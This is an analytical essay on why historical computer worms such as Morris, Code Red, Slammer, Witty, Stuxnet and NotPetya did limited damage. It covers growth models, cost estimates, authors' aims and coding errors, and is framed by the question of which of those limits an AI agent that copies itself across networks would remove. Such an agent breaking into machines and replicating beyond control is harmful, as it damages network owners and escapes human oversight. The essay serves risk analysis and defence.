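# Why computer worms did limited damage, and which of those limits a capable AI would remove

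## How worms spread and what sets the size of their damage

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person carrying it. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, took the word from a science fiction novel in 1982 and used it for harmless programs that did maintenance on a local network. Its present meaning dates from November 1988, when Robert T. Morris released a program that broke into several thousand machines on the early internet and brought many of them to a standstill. Worms are usually distinguished from viruses, which Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, define as code that attaches itself to files and needs some action by a user to spread. They concede that the line is not sharp.

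Between 1988 and 2017, worms stopped cash machines, hospitals and shipping lines, but the damage was limited each time. The reasons matter again because an AI agent that could break into other machines and set up working copies of itself would spread in much the same way, and some of those limits might not apply to it.

To get into a machine, a worm needs a flaw, which is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider run instructions on the machine by sending it a message. The machines that have the flaw and that the worm can reach are its vulnerable population, which is usually far smaller than the number of machines running the program. Weaver and colleagues counted about ten million machines running the Microsoft web server that the Code Red worm attacked in 2001. The worm infected some 360,000, which seems to have been nearly all of those that still had the flaw and were open to the public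 internet. A worm's payload is whatever it does on an infected machine besides spreading, such as encrypting files. Many worms have no payload, or one that does not work.

Defenders' two main tools are patching and filtering. A patch is a corrected version of the flawed program, which the maker releases and each machine's owner must install. Once installed, it permanently removes the machine from the vulnerable population. Filtering blocks the worm's traffic inside the network or at a firewall, a device that controls which messages may pass in or out. Because the flaw remains, filtering protects a machine only while the filter keeps working.

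### The growth equation

The two worms that researchers have measured best, Code Red and Slammer, found new victims by random scanning: each copy tried internet addresses chosen at random, out of about 4.3 billion, and infected whatever vulnerable machine it happened to hit. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this kind of growth with an equation that epidemiologists had long used for infectious disease:

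da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here a is the infected share of the vulnerable population, from 0 to 1, and t is time, so da/dt is how fast that share grows. K, the growth rate, is the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time while nearly all vulnerable machines are still clean. The last factor, 1 − a, is the share still clean.

If N machines are vulnerable and a fraction a of them are infected, then N · a machines are scanning. At the start, each infected machine finds K new victims an hour. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of its hits land on machines that already have the worm, so it finds only K/2, and when nine tenths are infected it finds K/10. In general, it finds K(1 − a). Multiplying this by N · a gives the new infections per hour, and dividing by N gives the growth rate of the infected fraction, da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

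Plotted against time, the solution is a stretched S. The curve is exponential at first, since every copy makes more copies at a steady pace and few of the machines it reaches are already infected. It is steepest at the halfway point. Then it flattens, even if nothing stops the worm, because more and more of the copies' attempts reach machines that are already infected.

Code Red provides a test of the equation. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the scans arriving at one site on 19 July 2001 and got a K of 1.8 an hour, with the halfway point just before 17:00 UTC. With one machine infected at the start and a population of 359,000, the equation takes about seven hours to reach the halfway point. Other researchers had first seen the fast-spreading version of the worm at about 10:00 UTC, seven hours before the fitted halfway point. Growth had nearly stopped some hours before a date check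 in the worm's code switched off its spreading at midnight.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues express K as the number of addresses each copy of the worm tries per unit of time, multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Patching half of the vulnerable machines before an outbreak therefore halves both K and the number of machines the worm can infect, and halving K gives everyone twice as long to react. When Code Red started spreading again on 1 August with the same code, Staniford and colleagues measured a K of only 0.7, which they attributed to owners having fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime.

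The equation treats all machines and connections as alike, ignores repairs made while the worm is spreading, and describes only an average outbreak. Early luck matters, because a worm that happens to find several victims in its first minutes keeps that lead throughout. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red, Moore and colleagues found that an average of 55% of vulnerable machines were infected after four hours, but in about one outbreak in twenty, more than 80% were.

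### Slammer, and why it slowed down

The fastest test of the equation came on 25 January 2003, when Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread among machines running a Microsoft database program. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, written for CAIDA, a San Diego research group that measures internet traffic, Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red's copies had spent most of their time waiting for replies from the addresses they tried, whereas only the capacity of the connection limited how fast Slammer's copies could spread.

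Going from one machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, because 16 doublings give 65,536. At 8.5 seconds each, that comes to about 140 seconds, but the true figure may be lower. The same researchers put K at 7 a minute, and 8.5 seconds is a minute divided by seven, which is the average time one copy needs to find one victim. Because the victims start scanning at once, the number of infected machines doubles sooner than that, in about 6 seconds by the equation, and 16 doublings then take just over a minute and a half.

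With a K of 7, the equation predicts that 90% of the vulnerable machines will be infected in less than two minutes, but Slammer took about ten. The data follow the curve very closely up to a point, and then the number of scans per second stops rising within seconds because the worm had filled the network. Early on, an average copy sent about 4,000 scans a second, so 75,000 copies at that pace would have sent some 300 million a second. The observed peak, reached after almost three minutes, was 55 million. New copies had to compete with old ones for the same bandwidth, and some networks shut down under the load.

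This congestion delayed Slammer's last infections by only minutes and did not prevent them. Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected. Slammer had no payload, so congestion was also the main form of damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the journal version of the same study, traces most of the disruption to infected machines that flooded their own organisation's connection or crashed its equipment. The disruption affected Bank of America cash machines, some airline flights, and the terminals that emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, used to enter 911 calls.

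### A simple accounting of damage

Slammer shows that the number of infected machines is only part of what makes an outbreak expensive. A rough account has four quantities in it:

damage ≈ (machines reached × harm per machine per day × days it lasts) + harm to the network itself

The possible limits on worms act on different parts of this:

| Part of the account | What can hold it down |
|---|---|
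| Machines reached | Patches installed before the outbreak; errors in the code that spreads the worm; filtering, if it comes early enough; a chance discovery that stops the spread |
| Harm per machine | What the author chose to put in the payload; errors in the payload |
| Days it lasts | How easily owners can clean and repair a machine; coordinated work to cut infected machines off from whoever controls them |
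| Harm to the network | Filtering, even when late; spare capacity |

The first three quantities multiply, so the benefit of reducing one depends on the size of the others. Suppose a patching campaign halves the number of machines that a worm reaches. This prevents an enormous loss if the payload would have wiped every disk, but only some cleanup and network traffic if there is no payload. So it makes little sense to ask what share of the credit patching deserves in general, and the answer for one outbreak may not apply to the next.

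Harm per machine is also an average over very unequal machines. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tried to work out from network names what kinds of computer the worm had infected in early August 2001. More than half had no name. Many of the rest were on home broadband or dial-up connections, and only about 0.5% of the total were recognisable as web servers, although the flaw was in web server software. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, so the researchers suspected that some were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Restarting such a machine removed the worm, but it could be reinfected until somebody patched it. An outbreak of the same size among hospital servers, or with a payload that survived a restart, would have done far more harm.

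### Nine outbreaks

Nine outbreaks between 1988 and 2017 cover most of the ways a worm can do harm or fail to. The figures for each outbreak's reach and cost need to be interpreted with some care.

The best counts of infected machines come from watching blocks of unused internet addresses. Since there is ordinarily no reason to send anything to these addresses, most of what arrives comes from scanning, and each sender is probably an infected machine. The count can still be too high or too low. Many providers give a home computer a new address each time it connects, so one machine may be counted several times. Moore and colleagues saw about two million addresses spreading Code Red over two weeks in August 2001, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. A whole office can also share one address, which makes the count too low. The CAIDA figure for Slammer, 74,856 addresses, is a lower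 bound because an error in how the worm chose its targets kept some copies from ever trying the watched addresses.

The public totals for most of the later outbreaks come from mixed evidence, from contacts with servers that defenders controlled to reports by repair tools, so only their orders of magnitude are safe to use. The table gives these in words.

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) is the widest collection of cost estimates. Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, gathered 93 published estimates for 24 events since 1998 and picked one figure for each event. Each event hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 money. Four of the nine worms are not on his list. Morris is too early, and the absence of Blaster, Witty and Stuxnet suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody has published an estimate that high for them.

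| Outbreak | What happened | Machines infected | Best published cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | Overloaded university and research machines across the early internet. It had no payload. | Several thousand | None on Johansmeyer's list, which starts in 1998 |
| Code Red, July 2001 | Defaced some websites and aimed a flood of traffic at the White House site. | 359,104 in under 14 hours | $2.6 billion, including later strains |
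| Slammer, January 2003 | Had no payload, but its traffic choked networks and the services that relied on them. | At least 74,856 | About $1 billion |
| Blaster, August 2003 | Spread among Windows computers in homes and offices and made many of them restart repeatedly. | Hundreds of thousands or more | None on the list |
| Witty, March 2004 | Attacked a small family of security products and gradually overwrote the disks of the machines running them. | Around ten thousand | None on the list |
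| Conficker, November 2008 | Joined Windows machines all over the world into a network that its operators could control and hardly used. | Millions | $9.1 billion |
| Stuxnet, discovered June 2010 | Spread widely, but did physical damage only to uranium-enrichment equipment in Iran. | Around a hundred thousand | None on the list |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Encrypted files and demanded a ransom, with British hospitals among its victims. | Hundreds of thousands | $4 billion |
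| NotPetya, June 2017 | Entered through Ukrainian tax software and destroyed data at companies far outside Ukraine. | No agreed total; at least 65 countries | $10 billion |

The dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation. A worm's cost does not depend only on how many machines it infects. Slammer infected about a fifth as many machines as Code Red, but its estimated cost was close to half as large because so much of its harm fell on networks.

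### How far to trust the cost figures

Moore and colleagues cite the often-repeated estimate that Code Red cost $2.6 billion, which comes from Computer Economics, a consulting firm in California. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) examined how that firm and its British rival Mi2g produced such estimates in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a report for the US Congress. Computer Economics collected data from its clients and from published surveys, calculated typical costs for cleanup, lost working time and lost sales, and scaled these up to the whole world. Mi2g used contacts in banking and insurance, monitoring of hacker forums, and its own formula. Neither firm published its model, so outsiders could not test it, and both sold security services. Cashell and colleagues consider the estimates anecdotal evidence rather than statistics.

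Mi2g and Computer Economics gave similar estimates of the damage from Code Red, $2.62 billion and $2.75 billion, but they differ widely on other outbreaks in the table that Cashell and colleagues compiled. For SoBig, a program that spread by email in 2003, Mi2g estimated $30.91 billion and Computer Economics $1.10 billion. For Klez, another email program, they estimated $14.89 billion and $0.75 billion. Since the two methods can differ by a factor of 28 on one outbreak, their close estimates for Code Red do not confirm each other.

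*Internet Quarantine* describes the $2.6 billion as the direct cost of recovering from the epidemic, although the firm's method also counts lost work and lost sales. The total comes to about $7,200 for each of the 359,000 machines, which is a lot for an infection that a restart would clear. Part of the reason must be that it includes Code Red II, a separate worm that took more work to clean up because it left a way in for later intruders. It also has to cover problems at sites that were never infected, such as routers and printers that crashed when the worm tried to infect them. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on the second digit of the estimate.

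The $10 billion figure for NotPetya comes from a more authoritative source but is hardly better supported. It is a White House estimate that the magazine *Wired* published in 2018 and that almost everyone has used since. Johansmeyer accepts it because of its source's standing, though he cannot show how anyone calculated it. The main competing estimate, from the research organisation Rand, ranges from $3 billion to $57 billion, and he excludes both ends as outliers. The three remaining figures fall between $8 billion and $10 billion, which he calls a tight range. But the $8 billion is his own figure, from what he describes as an off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop in 2023, and the other two are the White House estimate and a repetition of it.

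The other damage estimates are no more reliable. The $4 billion figure for WannaCry is a forecast by Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers. CBS News reported on 16 May 2017, four days into the outbreak, that losses could reach that amount, and it has since become the accepted total. All four sources for Conficker give nearly the same number, which Johansmeyer takes as a sign that they copied one another.

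It is harder to say whether the estimates are too high or too low. Security firms, and websites that depend on readers, benefit from high estimates. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, such as their share price, lawsuits and the fear of inviting another attack, and many could not estimate their losses anyway. In a 2003 survey that Cashell and colleagues discuss, which the FBI ran with an association of security professionals, 75% of the organisations reported financial losses from computer crime but only 47% could put a number on them.

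Rough estimates are enough to judge whether worm damage stayed within bounds. The table has damage estimates for five worms, which add up to about $41 billion in 2025 money. Natural disasters cost about $320 billion in 2024 alone. Even if the true damage from each worm were three times its estimate, the total would still be well under half of that.

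## What worm authors were trying to do

Worms may have done limited damage partly because most worm authors never tried to do more. Keith Bostic, a programmer who fought the Morris worm at Berkeley, told eWeek in *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) that most worm authors mean no harm and are mostly kids showing off. He added that the Morris worm would have been a lot worse if it had been written to delete data.

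Witty and NotPetya test this view because their authors did mean to destroy data. Comparing them with other worms is useful only if we know what the other worms' authors wanted, and the evidence on that ranges from sworn testimony to guesses based on a few hundred bytes of code.

| Outbreak | Apparent aim | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | See how widely a program could spread | His testimony; code with no destructive instructions | Strong that he meant no destruction, disputed beyond that |
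| Code Red | Flood the White House website | Target and slogan in the code | Strong for the target, nothing on the author |
| Slammer | Unknown | Absence of a payload | Weak |
| Blaster | Protest against Microsoft | Message and target in the code | Strong for the target; the original author is unknown |
| Witty | Destroy data on machines running one firm's products | Payload, timing, choice of first victims | Strong for destruction, weak for the reason |
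| Conficker | Make money from hijacked machines | The few programs its operators installed | Fair |
| Stuxnet | Damage Iranian enrichment equipment | Checks in the code; press reports | Strong for the target, fairly strong for the authors |
| WannaCry | Ransom | Ransom demand; US criminal complaint | Fairly strong |
| NotPetya | Destroy data in Ukraine | Ransom note that could not work; US indictment | Strong |

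### An experiment

Robert Morris is the only one of these authors to have explained himself in court. He told jurors at his trial in January 1990 that he wanted to see whether he could write a program "that would spread as widely as possible", according to the Associated Press in *Student Tells How ‘Worm’ Went Wild* (1990). He also said that he had taken steps to make it harmless.

*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decision upholding Morris's conviction, describes how he tried to keep his worm from using much computing time. Each copy checked whether a machine already had the worm and normally left it alone if so. Shutting a machine down, which typically happened every week or two, erased the worm. But Morris underestimated how often copies would try the same machine, so machines filled up with copies and stopped working.

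The judges wrote that Morris's goal was to demonstrate the inadequacy of network security. Two years earlier, a commission at Cornell, where he was a graduate student, had rejected a similar idea. It regarded greater awareness of security as an accidental by-product and suggested that Morris might have had no explicit purpose at all, according to Dennis Meredith's article in the university's newspaper, which circulated online as *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989). Morris declined an interview on his lawyer's advice, but the commission concluded that he probably wanted the worm to spread undetected and did not want to clog the computers, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*.

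The ruling is weaker evidence of Morris's motives than it looks. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause a loss, but the judges held that it only had to prove he intended to get into the computers without authorisation. The prosecution therefore did not have to disprove his account of why he released the worm.

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analysed the worm, was more cautious still. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, written before the trial, he argued that nobody could work out the motive from the code. He noted, as had most people who read it, that it had no instructions to damage anything, although its author plainly had the skill to add them, and no mechanism to stop the spread. It could also transfer twenty files but used only three, which made some people suspect that a fuller version was on its way.

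The sources support only that Morris wanted his worm to spread widely and probably did not want it to be destructive. This kept the harm to each machine down to lost working time, but it did not limit the number of machines infected, and he could not control the worm after releasing it. He considered sending out a second worm to hunt down the first, but gave up the idea after seeing how unpredictable the first had been.

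### Political targets, and a worm with no payload

Code Red was programmed to flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th of each month, and the websites it defaced displayed the words "Hacked by Chinese". This is good evidence that the target was political, but it doesn't indicate who chose it. Anyone could have written the slogan, and CAIDA found nothing to support or refute the involvement of Chinese hackers.

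The date check that stopped the worm's spread on the 20th was probably part of a schedule rather than a deliberate limit, since the flood began the same day and spreading could start again on the first of the next month.

Code Red's author gained access to some 359,000 machines and used it only to display a slogan and send a flood of traffic. Within weeks, somebody else released Code Red II, which used the same flaw to leave intruders a way to take full control of the machine. Code Red's author had the same access, so the choice of payload clearly kept the harm down.

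Blaster, released in August 2003, carried a message telling Bill Gates to stop making money and fix his software. Its copies were programmed to flood one of Microsoft's update addresses with traffic from 16 August. The message suggests a protest, but the planned attack was more malicious, since owners went to the update service for the patch. Nobody has publicly identified the original author. Jeffrey Lee Parson, a Minnesota teenager whom an American court sentenced to 18 months in prison, had released a modified version, so his case is little help in explaining why the original was written.

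The evidence of intent is thinnest for Slammer, which had no payload and whose author has never been publicly identified. The author may have been experimenting, may have released the worm unfinished, or may have wanted only to overload networks, which required no payload. Moore and colleagues wrote in their study of the worm that a malicious payload would probably have made its effects far more severe.

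### Worms for money

Conficker was probably written to make money. The main known use of its network of hijacked machines came in April 2009, when some of them received a program that sent spam and another that pretended to be antivirus software and asked for about $50 to remove imaginary infections. The earliest version of the worm had already tried to fetch a program from a website connected with the same kind of fraud. In 2011 Ukraine's security service, working with the FBI, acted against a group it accused of using Conficker to sell fake antivirus software. However, no court is known to have convicted anyone of writing the worm.

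Operators who wanted money had a reason to keep the machines working, because a broken computer cannot send spam and its owner will not use it to buy antivirus software. This limited the harm per machine quite strongly, but only while the operators stayed in the same business. They could have sent out a destructive program through the same channel.

WannaCry's ransom was $300 in Bitcoin per machine, rising to $600 after three days. In December 2017 the American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, and in September 2018 the US Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The complaint links WannaCry to earlier attacks, including a theft from Bangladesh's central bank, through shared code and email accounts. North Korea denies involvement, and no court has tried the case.

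The complaint gives stronger evidence of who was responsible than of their motive. The ransom had brought in only about $140,000 by August 2017, and paying was an unreliable way to get files back, so some observers doubted that money was the real aim. But security companies found that earlier versions, which could not spread so freely, had demanded ransoms from a small number of victims since February 2017. That fits an ordinary extortion scheme that later added a worm. Extortion also has a built-in limit, in principle, because victims stop paying if they learn that their files are gone for good.

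### Stuxnet's deliberate limits

Stuxnet is the clearest case of a worm whose authors limited it on purpose. They chose one target. The payload acted only on certain Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery, and only when these were connected to motor drives of two makes running at the speeds that uranium centrifuges need. On any other machine, the worm only spread. Symantec, a security company, counted about 100,000 infected machines by late September 2010, around 60% of them in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm had destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant.

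The worm also had limits on its spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three machines. The other routes led through local networks and shared project files, and the worm did not scan the internet for victims. It had an expiry date, 24 June 2012, after which copies stopped spreading. An older version that Symantec later found had a cut-off date of 4 July 2009.

The cap on USB sticks limited the outbreak less than one might expect, because it applied to each stick and not to the total. If every infected machine passed the worm to one new stick, and each stick infected three machines, the number of new infections would triple every round. Starting from one machine, the tenth round would infect 59,049 machines and the eleventh 177,147. The cap slowed the growth, but it would not have stopped the worm from reaching 100,000 machines. The expiry date ended the spread, but only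 two years after a Belarusian antivirus firm discovered the worm. The check on the target limited the damage most, because it reduced the harm on nearly all infected machines to the cost of cleaning them.

Secrecy is the most likely reason for Stuxnet's built-in limits, since the operation depended on the plant's engineers blaming their own equipment, and every extra copy made discovery more likely. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, thought the limits looked like the work of government lawyers who wanted to avoid harming bystanders. Both explanations could be true. *The New York Times* reported in June 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built the worm, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

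It is less clear whether the authors intended even this much spread. The same newspaper reported that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz. But each copy kept a list of the machines it had passed through, and Symantec traced these lists back to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the worm was spreading outside the plant from the start.

### Witty: destruction in a small population

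If worms did limited damage mainly because their authors had modest aims, worms written to destroy should have done much more. Witty is the first test of this. It began to spread on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time, a day after the public announcement of a flaw in firewall products from the American company Internet Security Systems (ISS). Each infected machine sent out 20,000 copies of the worm, overwrote a small, randomly chosen part of a disk, and repeated both steps until it crashed.

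The worm's author almost certainly meant to be destructive. In *Analyzing the Attacker*, Weaver and Ellis (2004) argue that he had probably tested the worm, because it had no major bugs. They add that an opportunist would have had better uses for the machines, such as building a network under his control. They think an experiment is unlikely, because he could have tested whether the payload slowed the spread on just a few machines. The explanations they are left with are that he was attacking a particular ISS customer, without concern for the others, or ISS itself, through the customers who trusted it.

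*Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) traced 135 infected machines to a single US military base. Of these, 110 had appeared within ten seconds of the start, far too fast for random scanning. The machines at the base were running the ordinary worm, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had probably started from a list of targets, and not from machines the attacker already controlled, as Weaver and Ellis had thought. They speculated that someone who knew about the flaw early, and also knew what software the base used, might be an ISS insider.

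A mailing-list reply, *analysis of the Witty worm*, called that allegation gratuitous. The criticism seems fair. People at the base, or contractors who worked there, could also have known which firewall it ran, and Weaver and Ellis had already listed other explanations for the author's speed. The evidence of malice comes from the payload, so it holds whether or not the author was an insider.

Witty did little damage in total because it could infect only about 12,000 machines. Its author had chosen to target one company's products, and only a small number of customers used the vulnerable version. The worm reached most of their machines within about 45 minutes, though a flaw in how it picked addresses spared roughly a tenth. Defenders could hardly have acted in time. A payload like Witty's would have destroyed far more data if Code Red had carried it, because Code Red infected about thirty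 times as many machines.

### NotPetya: destruction inside company networks

NotPetya began on 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day. It looked like ransomware, with a demand for $300 in Bitcoin. Analysts at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, soon found that the identification code on each victim's screen was random, so the attackers could not have used it to work out a decryption key for victims who paid. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018. In October 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility, and no court has tested the charges. Still, the payload, the date and the route of entry all suggest that the aim was destruction in Ukraine.

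The attackers got in through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. This was the first limit on the outbreak, because a company was largely out of reach if it neither used the program nor had a network connection to someone who did.

From there the worm spread through companies' internal networks, using a Windows flaw and passwords found on infected machines. Unlike Code Red and Slammer, it did not try random addresses across the open internet. Each company's network was therefore something like a separate vulnerable population, which the worm could fill quickly but could leave only if that network connected to another. This explains why its victims included large international businesses such as the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery company, TNT Express, while many poorly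 protected home computers escaped. The companies' networks carried the damage far from Ukraine.

The damage also ended sooner because victims could rebuild. NotPetya destroyed data but left the hardware usable, so a company with backups and enough staff could reinstall everything. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. That recovery also depended on one server that had survived by chance. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. Recovery was slower at Merck, which had to borrow doses of its own human papillomavirus vaccine from a US government stockpile because the attack had disrupted production.

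NotPetya has the highest cost estimate of the nine worms, even though Conficker infected far more machines. This partly supports Bostic's view, since an author who wants destruction can do much more harm per machine. But the outbreak still had limits that had nothing to do with its authors' goodwill.

Witty and NotPetya don't fully test the view, because both were meant to destroy but had narrow targets. Witty's author chose one company's customers, and NotPetya's authors chose one country. As far as anyone can tell, none of the nine worms' authors tried to destroy as much as possible wherever they could. If one had, we would have a much better idea of how strong the other limits are.

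### Destroying a machine and spreading from it

A worm that destroys its host also destroys a copy of itself that could have infected other machines, which could in theory limit destructive worms. In the growth equation, each infected machine infects K others an hour early in the outbreak. If it runs for L hours before failing, it infects K × L machines. When K × L is below one, the copies don't replace themselves and the outbreak dies out.

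Witty was far from that point. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, about one address in 358,000 was vulnerable. An average infected machine sent about 357 copies a second, so it needed about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, to hit a vulnerable machine. Half of the infected machines were still active twelve hours after the start. In that time, one copy would have hit about 40 vulnerable machines if none had already been infected. Weaver and Ellis also judged that the payload did not significantly slow the spread.

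NotPetya restarted each machine within about an hour of infecting it, and the main destruction began with the restart. An hour was usually enough for the worm to reach most of the machines it could reach inside a company network.

A destructive payload shortens a worm's spread because it disables the machines the worm spreads from. Witty's traffic fell quickly, partly because of filtering and cleaning but probably mostly because the machines carrying it were crashing. Conficker left its machines running, and defenders were still finding infected ones years later. A destructive payload can also make the loss last longer, since after the outbreak ends somebody still has to rebuild each wiped machine and recover whatever was on it.

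### Can anyone read an aim from code?

One could object that much of this is guesswork, because code can mislead, sometimes intentionally. For about the first day, many people mistook NotPetya for ransomware because it displayed a ransom note. Spafford quotes a colleague's remark that, for all anybody knew, the Morris worm might turn out to be an attempt to impress the actress Jodie Foster.

The objection is stronger against claims about motives than against claims about limits. Slammer wiped no disks because its code had no instructions for wiping them, and that explanation holds whether its author was kind, lazy or in a hurry. The author's reason matters for predicting whether the next author will make the same choice, but the evidence about reasons is poor. It consists of one man's testimony, some government accusations and a good deal of inference. Nine famous outbreaks are also a small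 sample, and an aim that was common among students in 1988 may not be common among intelligence services.

Some payloads did little harm partly because defenders stopped them. The White House moved its website to another address before Code Red's flood could hit it, and Microsoft withdrew the address that Blaster's copies were meant to flood. In both cases the author had planned more harm than the worm caused. But even a successful flood would only have put one website or update service out of action for some days. Neither worm carried a payload that would have destroyed the data on the hundreds of thousands of machines it infected.

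The objection is stronger for Conficker, because its operators could have sent any payload they liked. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, was blocking the web addresses through which infected machines received instructions, and that may be part of the reason so little happened. But by the spring of 2009 the operators had added a second channel, through which infected machines passed instructions directly to one another, and the group could not block it in the same way. The operators used this channel in April to send out the spam program and the fake antivirus software, then did almost nothing more, so defence alone does not explain why they did so little. They may have wanted only modest profits, or they may have become afraid of being caught, since the worm was in the news worldwide and Microsoft was offering $250,000 for information leading to their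 arrest. The public evidence is not enough to tell which.

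## Errors in the worms' own code

Some worms did less harm than their authors intended because of mistakes in their code. Analysts usually take a new worm apart within days and publish what they find, so we know many of these mistakes in detail. It is much harder to tell how much each mistake mattered, because that depends on what the worm would have done without it. The best evidence comes from Code Red, which somebody released with an error and then, a week later, without it.

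### Code Red with and without its error

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that calculates a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The version of Code Red that appeared on 12 July 2001 had a fixed seed, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A newly infected machine spent its time on addresses that earlier copies had already tried, and most of these belonged to machines that were already infected or did not have the flaw the worm exploited.

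Lemos (2001) reported in *"Code Red" worm claims 12,000 servers* that this version had infected almost 11,900 servers by the morning of 18 July. A customer of eEye Digital Security, the company that had discovered the flaw, got this number by counting the machines that attacked an address on the shared list. Another version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore and colleagues found it identical to the earlier one except that the seed now differed from copy to copy.

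| | Fixed seed | Varying seed |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | 12 July 2001 | 19 July 2001 |
| Machines infected | Almost 11,900 in about six days | 359,104 in under 14 hours |
| Average per hour | About 80 | About 26,000 |

The change is visible in the logs of Chemical Abstracts Service, an Ohio organisation that recorded scans of its network. In each of the first nine hours of 19 July, between 2,450 and 2,685 machines scanned the network. Three hours later the figure was 26,823, and by mid-afternoon it was over 115,000.

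On the night after the outbreak, Stuart Staniford, one of the researchers who described the growth equation, used these logs to explain the difference. When copies choose their targets independently, each of the N · a infected machines finds K(1 − a) new victims an hour. When all copies work through one list at the same speed, the later ones just repeat the first one's work, so together they find only K(1 − a) an hour. The number of infected machines then rises in a straight line. Staniford concluded that such a worm could not have caused the sudden rise on 19 July.

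Staniford's model of the fixed-seed version is too simple, however. With a K of 1.8, a single copy would have found about 260 victims in six days, but the worm infected almost 11,900. He did allow that some copies would get a little ahead of the first one. Copies on faster machines probably pulled ahead and found new victims, and the count may include some machines several times because their addresses changed. The error seems to have slowed the worm a great deal, but not to the speed of a single copy.

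Probably nothing else explains the gap in spread between the two versions. They used the same flaw and had the same payload, and any owners who installed the patch in the week between them made the later outbreak smaller. *The Code Red Worm*, a 2001 column in *Communications of the ACM*, says that the later version also stopped defacing websites, but CAIDA found that it still defaced them, and such a change would hardly have affected the spread anyway.

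The author may also have started the later version from more machines, but this would have given it little more than a head start. At a K of 1.8, starting from 100 machines instead of one brings the whole outbreak forward by about two and a half hours.

Because the seed was fixed, every new copy tried the machines early in the list. *Initial analysis of the .ida "Code Red" Worm* (Maiffret, 2001) warned that this would flood those machines with traffic, and that repeat infections could bring a server down. Anyone who watched one address on the list could also identify the infected machines. This gave defenders an unusually good count, but intruders could have used the same method to find servers to take over.

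### Gaps in the addresses that Slammer and Witty tried

Errors in Slammer's code had little effect on how far it spread, although it is often cited as another worm that errors held back. The errors limited each copy to trying only part of the internet, but copies on different machines covered different parts. *Inside the Slammer Worm* concludes that together the copies probably tried every address about equally often.

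The errors mainly hindered researchers. They made CAIDA's count a lower bound, prevented an accurate measurement of the first minutes, and made it hard to compile a list of infected machines, a task that Code Red's fixed seed had made easy.

Witty's error did leave some machines out. Kumar and colleagues found that the worm could never generate 431,554,560 addresses, or 10.05% of the total, and that it generated the same number of addresses twice as often as the rest. They estimated that about 10% of the vulnerable machines escaped, since the missing addresses were spread fairly evenly across the internet. Of the machines that Witty infected in its first 75 minutes, it reached half of those at the doubly tried addresses within 1,000 seconds, but only about a third of those at ordinary addresses.

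The true number of machines spared may be somewhat smaller. Of the 12,451 infected addresses that CAIDA saw in those 75 minutes, 404 were ones the worm could not have generated. Some of these machines were probably on the attacker's starting list, and others monitored traffic for a whole network and could be infected by a message sent to another machine. If vulnerable machines were as common among the addresses the worm could not generate as elsewhere, about 1,350 had such addresses. Subtracting the 404 that were infected anyway leaves around 950 spared, or 7% of all vulnerable machines.

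Another of the attacker's mistakes had no effect on the spread but may have helped investigators. One machine ran different code from all the others, sent the worm only to addresses with a repeating pattern, and infected nobody. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had launched the worm from this machine, which belonged to a customer of a European internet provider, and they gave its address to the police.

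Conficker's random scanning could reach only about a quarter of all internet addresses because of an error in its code. It still infected millions of machines, partly because it also spread through local networks and on USB sticks.

### Worms that crashed their victims

The last section showed that an outbreak dies out if the average infected machine fails before infecting at least one other. Something like this may have happened to some variants of Zotob, a worm that attacked Windows 2000 computers in August 2005. BetaNews' *Buggy Code Halts Spread of Zotob* reported that mistakes in these variants made infected machines restart continuously, so most did not have time to pass the worm on. According to the article, the mistakes also gave companies time to install a patch that Microsoft had released the week before.

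Zotob's error, which made infected computers restart, probably reduced the number of machines it infected. This is a reporter's judgement, and there is no version of Zotob without the error to compare. Windows 2000 was already an old system, so the worm might have stayed small anyway. The error probably also made each infection worse, because the restarts were most of the harm. The worm hit the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, ABC and CNN, and CNN interrupted its news to show its own newsroom computers restarting.

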